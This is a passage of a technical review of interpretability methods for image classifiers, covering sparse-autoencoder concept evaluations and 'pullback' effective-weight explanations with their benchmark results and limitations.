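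The researchers' strongest evidence comes from removing features. The class "freight car" depended on features for containers, wheels and graffiti, which often covers freight cars in ImageNet. For each of seven classes, they used a single image to choose a misleading feature like graffiti, then switched it off. The network became better at telling real examples from pictures that contained only the misleading cue. Its score rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while accuracy on ImageNet barely changed. This test doesn't depend only on a person having labeled the feature correctly.

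### Do the labels fit the features?

High ratings from people are weaker evidence than they seem. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built sparse autoencoders with random feature directions or activation patterns. These scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders, and did about as well at changing a network's behavior (0.73 against 0.72). The tests didn't focus on image classifiers, but they show why a comparison with single channels isn't enough. Kim and colleagues' blind ratings had no random features to compare against.

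Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, tested features against attributes that people had marked in bird photographs. They matched up to three features to each attribute, then used an image generator to change one attribute at a time, such as a plain belly to a striped one. If, on balance, the change switched on the features for "striped" in 40% of image pairs and switched off those for "plain" in 30%, the score would be 0.7.

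Many features matched an attribute statistically but didn't respond properly to the edits. With the TopK version, the statistical match improved as the number of features grew to 2,048, while the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. All the autoencoders did much worse than a simple classifier trained to recognize the attributes from the same network's output, so the network held information about the attributes that the individual features didn't isolate. The older measures that Klotz and colleagues tried couldn't reliably distinguish a trained autoencoder from an untrained one.

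*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to test whether a feature has a describable meaning. The model infers a concept from captions of image patches that activate the feature, then predicts how strongly the feature will respond to new patches. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual responses. Across 27 combinations of autoencoder, network and dataset, the average score never exceeded 0.43, even though the autoencoders reproduced the network's responses well. Most standard measures didn't agree with this score or with one another.

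A low score might reflect poor captions rather than a meaningless feature. The language model's scores correlated with those given by 16 people (0.62), but the comparison covered only two features and 14 images, so the true correlation could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87.

### The grid, the names and the number of concepts

A concept map usually has no more cells than an ordinary heatmap, although CRP assigns values to individual pixels. CRAFT's maps for ResNet-50 often come from Grad-CAM, and a sparse autoencoder gives one value per feature for each patch. In *Archetypal SAE*, the patches form a 7 by 7 grid for one network and a 14 by 14 grid for DINOv2. One of the DINOv2 features responds to the edges of petals, but its map can only mark the patches that contain those edges.

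People, or sometimes another AI model, name the features. Another DINOv2 feature responds to barbers but not to their customers. "Barber" is a reasonable name, but the feature might respond to a posture or to a hand holding scissors, and the example images may not show which. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) adds that showing the most active patches works only when a feature depends on something in one place, which may not be the case because a transformer mixes information between patches.

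The researcher also chooses how many concepts to look for. With too few, stripes and grass might merge into one concept, since zebras often stand on grass. With too many, one concept can split, as in Klotz and colleagues' example of "striped belly" dividing into one feature for stripes and another for bellies. Neither version is necessarily wrong, but they could lead users to different conclusions about what the network needs.

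### Different runs can give different concepts

Training starts from random weights, so the same autoencoder trained twice on the same images can learn different features. Fel and colleagues measured this by pairing the features of two runs as closely as possible and averaging their similarity, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The TopK version scored 0.54 on DINOv2. They suggest, as a rough reading, that half the concepts reappear in a second run and the rest are new, although many partly changed concepts could give the same average. In one case, the second most important concept for "rabbit" had no close counterpart in the other run.

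Versions of non-negative factorization scored about 0.93, but they reproduced the network's responses much less accurately. CRAFT's factorization has no unique solution either, though its developers report little variation between runs.

*Archetypal SAE* introduces a version that keeps every concept close to a weighted average of real responses. With $C$ for 32,000 typical responses, the patterns are

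$$D = WC + \Lambda,$$

where each row of $W$ holds non-negative weights that add up to 1, and $\Lambda$ is a small correction. This raised the stability from 0.54 to 0.93 with almost no loss of accuracy in reproducing the responses.

A method can be stable and still give the wrong concepts, so the researchers also tested it on collages of four objects, such as different gems, where they knew the right answer. For each object, they measured how accurately the best single feature indicated whether the object was present. On DINOv2, accuracy rose from 81% with the TopK version to 94%. The objects in a collage lie side by side, so the test doesn't show whether the method can separate properties that occur in the same place, such as the color and shape of a salamander's spots.

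## 2022–2026: Full-resolution features from a network's effective weights

Concept maps mostly keep the coarse grid of the layer they come from, and an image generator can add detail of its own. The network's weights may also provide detail. For any one photograph, nearly all of a classifier's arithmetic reduces to one weight for each pixel value, and these weights form a full-color, full-resolution picture. In an ordinary network, that picture is mostly speckle. Researchers first made it readable by training or building networks differently, and more recently by changing only how they calculate the picture.

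### One set of weights for one photograph

A ReLU multiplies its input by 1 if the input is positive and by 0 if it isn't. Once a photograph has determined which ReLUs are on, the rest of the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so all its layers collapse into one. Here is a network with two pixels, $a$ and $b$, and two ReLUs, whose outputs it multiplies by 3 and 4 to get the class score:

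| | Image with $a=2$, $b=1$ | Image with $a=1$, $b=3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Input of the first ReLU, $2a-b$ | 3 (on) | −1 (off) |
| Input of the second ReLU, $b-a$ | −1 (off) | 2 (on) |
| Class score | 3 × 3 = 9 | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| Effective weights of $a$ and $b$ | 6 and −3 | −4 and 4 |
| Effective weights times pixels | 12 − 3 = 9 | −4 + 12 = 8 |

For each image, one weight per pixel reproduces the score exactly, but the two images have different weights. In general,

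$$f(x) = W(x)\,x,$$

where $f(x)$ is the list of class scores and $W(x)$ is a table with a row for each class and a column for each pixel value. For ResNet-50, that is 1,000 rows of 150,528 weights. Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2026), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, call the row for one class its pullback:

$$\nu_c(x) = W(x)^{\top} e_c, \qquad S_c(x) = \nu_c(x)^{\top} x,$$

where $e_c$ is a list with a 1 for class $c$ and a 0 for every other class.

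The equation leaves out biases, the constants that a network adds to its weighted sums. If the first ReLU's input were $2a-b+0.5$, the first image would score 10.5, and 1.5 of that would come from the bias rather than from either pixel.

A row of $W(x)$ has the same shape as the photograph, so one can display it as an image, with gray for zero. Each pixel has a signed weight for red, green and blue. If the red weight is positive and the blue weight is negative, making that pixel redder and less blue raises the score. A saliency map reduces the three weights to one number, but an image that keeps all three can show an orange stripe as orange.

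In a ReLU network without smooth switches, this row is exactly the gradient, because a small enough change to the photograph doesn't switch any ReLU. So the first gradient maps of 2013 were made from effective weights, with the color and sign removed. They were noisy because these weights change abruptly from one image to the next.

### Networks trained or built to have readable weights

Some networks do have gradients that look like objects. Adversarial training produces them by making every training image slightly harder. Before each update, a program alters the image, within a limit $\epsilon$, so as to make the network's error as large as possible. The network then trains on the altered image:

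$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\delta$ for the alteration, $y$ for the correct class and $L$ for the error.

A classifier with a single layer shows why this cleans up the weights. If the program can change each pixel value by up to $\epsilon$, it can lower the class score by $\epsilon\sum_i |w_i|$. With 150,528 weights of size 0.001 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.01, each altered value lowers the score by only 0.00001, but together they lower it by about 1.5. Training therefore discourages weight on pixels that contribute little to recognizing the object.

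*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) found that the gradients of adversarially trained networks follow the edges and main features of objects. Large changes to an image along these gradients also produced recognizable features of another class, while changes along an ordinary network's gradients looked like noise.

But the clean gradient explains the robust network, which usually classifies ordinary photographs less accurately than a standard one and has learned not to use some of the faint patterns that other networks use. If a hospital's classifier depends on such a pattern, someone who trains a robust copy and looks at its gradients could miss the problem.

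*B-cos Networks* (2022) builds the readability into the architecture instead. In place of the usual weighted sum, each unit computes

$$\hat{w}^{\top}x \cdot |\cos(x, \hat{w})|^{B-1},$$

where $\hat{w}$ is the unit's weights scaled to length 1, and the cosine measures how well the input's pattern matches them. With $B=2$, take two inputs of length 10, one with a cosine of 0.9 and one with a cosine of 0.1. The ordinary weighted sums are 9 and 1, and the B-cos outputs are 8.1 and 0.1. A good match now counts 81 times as much as a poor one instead of nine times, so a unit gives a large response only when its weights resemble the input. Training for high scores on the correct classes therefore pushes the effective weights toward patterns in the photographs.

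The cosine factor is a single number that multiplies the unit's weights, so the network still reduces to $W(x)x$. Leaving out the biases makes this reduction exact. The network also receives each color together with its complement, so a black pixel enters as (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1). A B-cos explanation can therefore give a black pixel some of the credit, unlike gradient times input.

B-cos networks are nearly as accurate as ordinary ones on ImageNet, but they have to be trained. *B-cosification* (2024) reduces the training needed by converting an existing network's layers and training it a little further. The resulting pictures explain the converted network, so they suit someone who plans to use it but are less useful for auditing a network already in service. CAM had a similar limitation, since its modified VGG could not fully explain the original.

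Satkiewicz and colleagues argue that conversion may be unnecessary because the effective weights of ordinary pretrained networks already align meaningfully with the image. They argue that hard switches in the backward pass hide much of this alignment.

### When effective weights are not the gradient

In a transformer, the pullback and the gradient differ even without softened switches. Many transformers use GELU, which multiplies its input $z$ by $\Phi(z)$, the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. For an input of −1, $\Phi(z)$ is 0.16, so the effective weight is 0.16 and the output is −0.16. The gradient there has the opposite sign, −0.08, because raising the input slightly makes the output more negative. Multiplying the effective weight by the input gives the output, while the gradient measures how the output responds to a small change in the input.

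The difference comes from the product rule. Since $S_c = \sum_j \nu_j x_j$, apart from biases, its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i} = \nu_i + \sum_j x_j \frac{\partial \nu_j}{\partial x_i}.$$

The first term is the pullback. The second accounts for how the weights change when a pixel changes. In a ReLU network the second term is zero except exactly where a ReLU switches, but in a transformer it is usually nonzero.

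To calculate the pullback through an attention layer, Satkiewicz and colleagues fix the attention weights, which set how much each token draws on the others, at the values they had for the photograph. They send the signal back only through the content the tokens exchanged, not through the calculation of those weights. They treat normalization layers the same way, holding the average and the spread constant.

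This removes a source of noise, but also some of the evidence. Suppose whiskers in one patch cause its token to take 90% of its mixture from a patch showing the ears, instead of 10%. The pullback correctly gives the ears nine times as much weight, but leaves out the whiskers' role in causing that increase.

*DAVE* (2026) also starts from the effective weights of a vision transformer. Satkiewicz and colleagues describe it as refining the pullback by averaging over altered copies of the image, including shifted or otherwise transformed ones. The averaging should help with patterns caused by the borders between patches, since those borders fall in different places on a shifted image. It requires many runs of the network, which a softened switch avoids.

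### A softer switch on the way back

A cat detector may combine many smaller patterns, some of which appear clearly in a given photograph and others only faintly. The ordinary backward pass drops a pattern completely if the input to its ReLU is −0.1, but counts it in full if the input is 0.1. Satkiewicz and colleagues argue that the resulting picture looks fragmented partly because so many patterns are near the threshold of zero.

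Their soft pullback leaves the forward pass alone, so the network's scores stay exactly the same. On the way back, it replaces the ReLU's 0 or 1 with

$$\tilde{g}(z) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{z}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\tau$ is the width of the switch. They use a width of 0.6, which gives these values:

| Input of the ReLU | −2 | −0.6 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backward switch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
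| Soft backward switch | 0.0004 | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.9996 |

A ReLU that is firmly on or off behaves as before. Only those near the threshold change much.

Max pooling gets similar treatment. Ordinarily, the largest value in each window receives the whole backward signal. The soft version divides the signal among all the values in proportion to $e^{z/0.3}$, where $z$ is the value. For a window with the values 1.0, 0.9, 0.2 and 0, the shares are 55%, 39%, 4% and 2%, so the second-largest value still receives part of the signal.

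One of the paper's small examples, given here with made-up numbers, shows how this stabilizes the picture. One unit has weights of 1 on four pixels and raises the score. Another has weights of 1 on only the last two of those pixels and lowers it. The first unit is strongly on. The second has an input of 0.1, which a slight change to the image lowers to −0.1. The hard pullback then jumps from (1, 1, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1, 1), while the soft one only moves from (1, 1, 0.43, 0.43) to (1, 1, 0.57, 0.57).

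However, a soft pullback no longer reproduces the class score. If two ReLUs have inputs of 1 and −0.1 and the score is the sum of their outputs, the score is 1. With soft switches, the weights times the pixels give 0.95 × 1 + 0.43 × (−0.1), or about 0.91. The gap can grow over many layers. The discrepancy is easy to miss because the argument for pullbacks begins with an exact equation for the score.

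The soft pullback is meant to estimate the average of the exact pullbacks for similar images. If a ReLU's input is normally distributed around its current value $z$ with standard deviation $\tau$, then $\Phi(z/\tau)$ is exactly the probability that the ReLU is on. The derivation extends this to a whole network by assuming that the ReLUs vary independently. In a convolutional layer they don't, because neighboring cells depend on overlapping pixels. The method also uses the same $\tau$ in every layer, which Satkiewicz and colleagues list as a limitation.

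### Climbing along the pullback

A single soft pullback shows a direction in which to change the photograph. Pullback ascent takes a step in that direction, recalculates the pullback for the new image, and repeats:

$$x^{(t+1)} = x^{(t)} + \alpha\, \frac{\tilde{\nu}_c(x^{(t)})}{\lVert \tilde{\nu}_c(x^{(t)}) \rVert}.$$

The standard setting is five steps of length $\alpha = 20$. One step, spread evenly over all the values in a 224-pixel image, would change each by only about 0.05. The explanation is the total change, $x^{(5)} - x$, and one can also look at the altered photograph.

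Feature accentuation does something similar, but it needs random crops, an image represented as a sum of waves and a penalty for drifting from the original, none of which pullback ascent uses. When Satkiewicz and colleagues followed the soft pullback, they got sharp structures that a person can associate with the class, whereas the same steps along the ordinary gradient mostly gave images that looked like noise. In ResNet-50 and VGG the exact pullback is the gradient, so only the softened switches can explain the difference.

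The method works for any class, including one that isn't in the picture. The paper shows photographs changed toward "mosque", "mud turtle" and "sidewinder" (a snake), and ostrich features appear in photographs without ostriches. As with feature accentuation, these pictures show what would raise the "ostrich" score, not that the original photograph contained evidence for an ostrich. An ascent picture for the class the network chose is ambiguous in the same way. If it adds stripes to a cat, the network responds to stripes in that place, but the stripes in the original may have contributed little.

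Satkiewicz and colleagues see this as useful for counterfactual images, which are meant to show what would have to change. It is also why a single soft pullback is safer for showing what evidence is already in the image. But a soft pullback still shows weights, which can be large where the photograph contains nothing that matches them. Multiplying the weights by the pixel values would give contributions, but with soft switches these would add up only roughly to the score.

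### Results on 1,000 photographs

The November 2026 version of the paper tests pullbacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50, VGG-11 and a pyramid vision transformer, which starts from finer patches than an ordinary vision transformer. According to the February version, the pyramid transformer was chosen partly because its explanations were better, so the results may not carry over to the more common ordinary vision transformers.

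The researchers replaced gradients with pullbacks in four procedures: a single map, repeated ascent, SmoothGrad, and FusionGrad, which adds noise to the network's weights as well as the image. They tested each procedure on three networks with five measures, for a total of 60 comparisons. Pullbacks did better in 46 and worse in seven, and the differences in the other seven were within the margin of error.

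The table gives some of the ResNet-50 results. Focus measures how much of a map falls on the target class. It normally uses a mosaic of four photographs, two of which show that class, so a map unrelated to the class would score about 0.5. The correlation column compares the map's values for patches of the image with the change in the classifier's score when those patches are covered. Sensitivity is the largest change in the map under slight changes to the image, relative to the size of the map's values.

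| ResNet-50 | Infidelity (lower is better) | Focus (higher is better) | Correlation (higher is better) | Sensitivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 83.3 | 0.634 | 0.241 | 0.952 |
| Soft pullback | 6.0 | 0.746 | 0.389 | 0.119 |
| Gradient ascent | 29.5 | 0.584 | 0.278 | 1.267 |
| Pullback ascent | 5.4 | 0.726 | 0.382 | 0.244 |
| SmoothGrad | 66.9 | 0.640 | 0.331 | 0.639 |
| SmoothGrad with pullbacks | 8.1 | 0.713 | 0.326 | 0.220 |
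| Integrated Gradients | 66.8 | 0.626 | 0.244 | 0.788 |

The drop in infidelity from 83.3 to 6.0 is the most impressive result. The test replaced square patches of the photographs with random noise, and the soft pullback was a much better guide than the gradient to what happens when part of the picture is covered, which is usually what people want to know. The gradient is only meant to be right for tiny changes, so its poor score on these large ones doesn't show that it is wrong about the network. As in deletion tests, the altered photographs are unfamiliar to the network, which may affect the result.

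Pullbacks scored better in all 12 comparisons on infidelity, all 12 on focus and 11 of 12 on sensitivity, but in only 11 of 24 on the two measures based on correlation. Some of these 46 improvements were small. For ascent on the transformer, for example, focus rose from 0.551 to 0.554.

The transformer results are weaker overall. For single maps, infidelity fell from 8.9 to 6.3 and focus rose from 0.557 to 0.617, but the correlation was only 0.119. The sensitivity of 1.07 was slightly worse than the gradient's, and it means that a barely visible change to the photograph could alter the map by more than the map's own size. (Infidelity depends on the scale of a network's scores, so the transformer's lower figures don't mean that its maps are better than ResNet-50's.)

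The February version of the paper reported that single pullbacks of transformers often highlighted the background. To correct this, it used a double pullback, which moved the image slightly along the first pullback and then calculated a second one. The November version uses repeated ascent instead. On the transformer, ascent reduces infidelity to 1.6 but also lowers focus, so no single picture is best on both measures.

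Making the pooling layer's switch almost hard left ResNet-50's infidelity at about 5.8 but raised its sensitivity from 0.119 to 0.332. Narrowing the ReLU switch to 0.3 raised infidelity to 25.5. The ReLU softening therefore accounts for most of the reduction in infidelity, and the pooling softening for much of the stability. The results are fairly steady for ReLU widths between 0.5 and 1.

More ascent steps make the class's features more visible but spread them more widely, so the most striking pictures are not the best at showing where the evidence is. On ResNet-50, focus fell from 0.746 after one step to 0.726 after five and 0.674 after ten.

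On a laptop graphics card, explaining ten photographs took 0.10 seconds with a soft pullback and 0.42 seconds with pullback ascent. The gradient took 0.06 seconds, SmoothGrad 2.6 seconds and Integrated Gradients 9.4 seconds.

### How much the pictures depend on the class

The paper also measures the correlation between each map for the correct class and a map for a randomly chosen class, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Pullback ascent does worst, averaging 0.212 on ResNet-50, compared with 0.002 for gradient ascent.

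Satkiewicz and colleagues suggest that this partly reflects features that the classes share. Ascent gradually turns structures in the photograph into those of the target class, so a curved edge might become part of a neck for one class and part of a handle for another. The two pictures would then overlap even though each is specific to its class. This explanation is plausible and testable. Shared features should make the maps for two breeds of dog more alike than the maps for a dog and a mosque. If any two classes overlapped about equally, a general tendency to redraw the photograph's edges would be a better explanation.

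The averages also understate the size of the correlations, because negative values cancel positive ones. The last column of this table, calculated from the other two, gives the typical size of the correlation regardless of sign.

| ResNet-50 | Average correlation | Standard deviation over images | Typical size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.032 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Soft pullback | 0.062 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
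| Gradient ascent | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Pullback ascent | 0.212 | 0.19 | 0.28 |

By this reading, the single soft pullback depends less cleanly on the class than the ascent version does. Its maps for two classes are often fairly similar or fairly close to opposite. Opposite maps have the same shapes with the colors reversed, so adding the pattern raises one class's score and lowers the other's. A person who looked only at the shapes could easily miss this difference.

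Softening seems to cause this. As the ReLU switch widened from 0.3 to 1, the standard deviation for single maps rose from 0.26 to 0.45. With an extremely wide switch, every ReLU would pass back half its signal regardless of the photograph, so the picture for a class would hardly depend on the photograph. That would also make the picture stable, so low sensitivity alone isn't a good reason to prefer a wide switch.

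The focus scores are more encouraging. Soft pullbacks put about 75% of their weight on the right photographs in a mosaic for ResNet-50 and 61% for VGG, which is clearly better than chance but well short of what one would expect from the best examples. A map with the same shapes for every class could consistently favor the right photographs only if its signs changed appropriately.

### A vivid picture as evidence

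When the first version of the work appeared in July 2025, a reader objected online that its striking pictures were weaker evidence than they seemed, because other saliency methods had produced convincing pictures that turned out to be illusions. The author replied that there were theoretical reasons to think the method was faithful. The author added that five simple steps, with no other constraints, produced features that were specific to the image and the class and that a person would also pick out.

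When pullback ascent adds ostrich features to a photograph that doesn't contain an ostrich, the result is good evidence that the method reveals something the network learned. Guided backpropagation can make a picture of a cat look detailed by copying the cat, but this photograph has no ostrich to copy. Pullback ascent doesn't use an image generator either, so the features have to come from the classifier's weights. This is a much better argument than the fact that people would pick out the same features, which only shows that the pictures are plausible. The same strange pictures do count against using ascent to show what evidence was already in the photograph.

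That argument is weaker for a picture of the class already in the photograph, where detail could come from either source. In the February version, Satkiewicz and colleagues judged that their ResNet-50 maps looked most like those of Guided Grad-CAM, whose fine lines remain when the later layers have random weights. They reported far better scores than Guided Grad-CAM, but because the maps look similar, they need the same randomization test, which the paper doesn't include.

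Soft pullbacks would probably pass a weight-randomization test. They keep the negative signals that guided backpropagation discards and change only how much of each signal gets through, so with random weights the contributions should mostly cancel into noise. Resetting the network's last layer and redrawing the maps would test this in minutes.

The November tests also leave out Grad-CAM, the method most people would be replacing. Infidelity would put Grad-CAM at a disadvantage because its heatmap has no color or negative values, but focus would be a fair comparison. The paper also doesn't test whether the pictures help people predict a classifier's answers. The kit foxes and red foxes would be a good test case because neither heatmaps nor CRAFT's concepts helped with them, but a picture that exaggerated an ear's width or pointed tip might help.

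### From a hidden linear model to a local average

The explanation of why pullbacks work has changed more than the method. One can write the class score as a sum over paths, each of which runs from one pixel value to the score through one unit in every layer:

$$S_c(x) = \sum_{\pi} w_{\pi}\, g_{\pi}(x)\, x_{\pi},$$

where $x_\pi$ is the pixel value at the start of path $\pi$, $w_\pi$ is the product of the weights along it, and $g_\pi(x)$ is the product of its switches. In a ReLU network, $g_\pi(x)$ is 1 if every ReLU on the path is on and 0 otherwise.

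The first version argued that training settles on a fixed way of switching the paths, after which the network behaves much like a linear model of these path features, which is linear in the transformed inputs rather than the pixels. On this view, the gradient is noisy because it reflects one crude sample of the switches, and a softened backward pass recovers the linear model's more regular weights. If this were true of trained networks, it would be important beyond its use for explanations.

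By November 2026, Satkiewicz and colleagues had moved the path view to an appendix, where they offer it as a hypothesis for future work. They suggest that the strongest paths become mostly fixed early in training. Their main argument is now the more modest claim that a soft pullback approximates the average of the exact pullbacks around a photograph.

This retreat seems right, since good scores for the pictures are little evidence of how training proceeds. It doesn't answer another objection from the 2025 discussion, that a network is linear only locally and much of what is interesting is how it departs from linearity. In the two-pixel network at the start, the weights were 6 and −3 for one image and −4 and 4 for the other. Each pair fully accounts for its image's score, but neither shows what made the network switch from one pair to the other.

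The local-average argument also fits the test results less well than expected. On a ResNet-50, SmoothGrad already averages exact pullbacks over noisy copies of the photograph. If soft pullbacks were simply a faster way to get that average, the two should score about the same, but SmoothGrad's infidelity is 66.9 and the soft pullback's is 6.0. Part of the gap may come from averaging too few copies, or from pixel noise being a poor stand-in for how real photographs differ. Softening may also help for a reason that neither version of the theory has identified.
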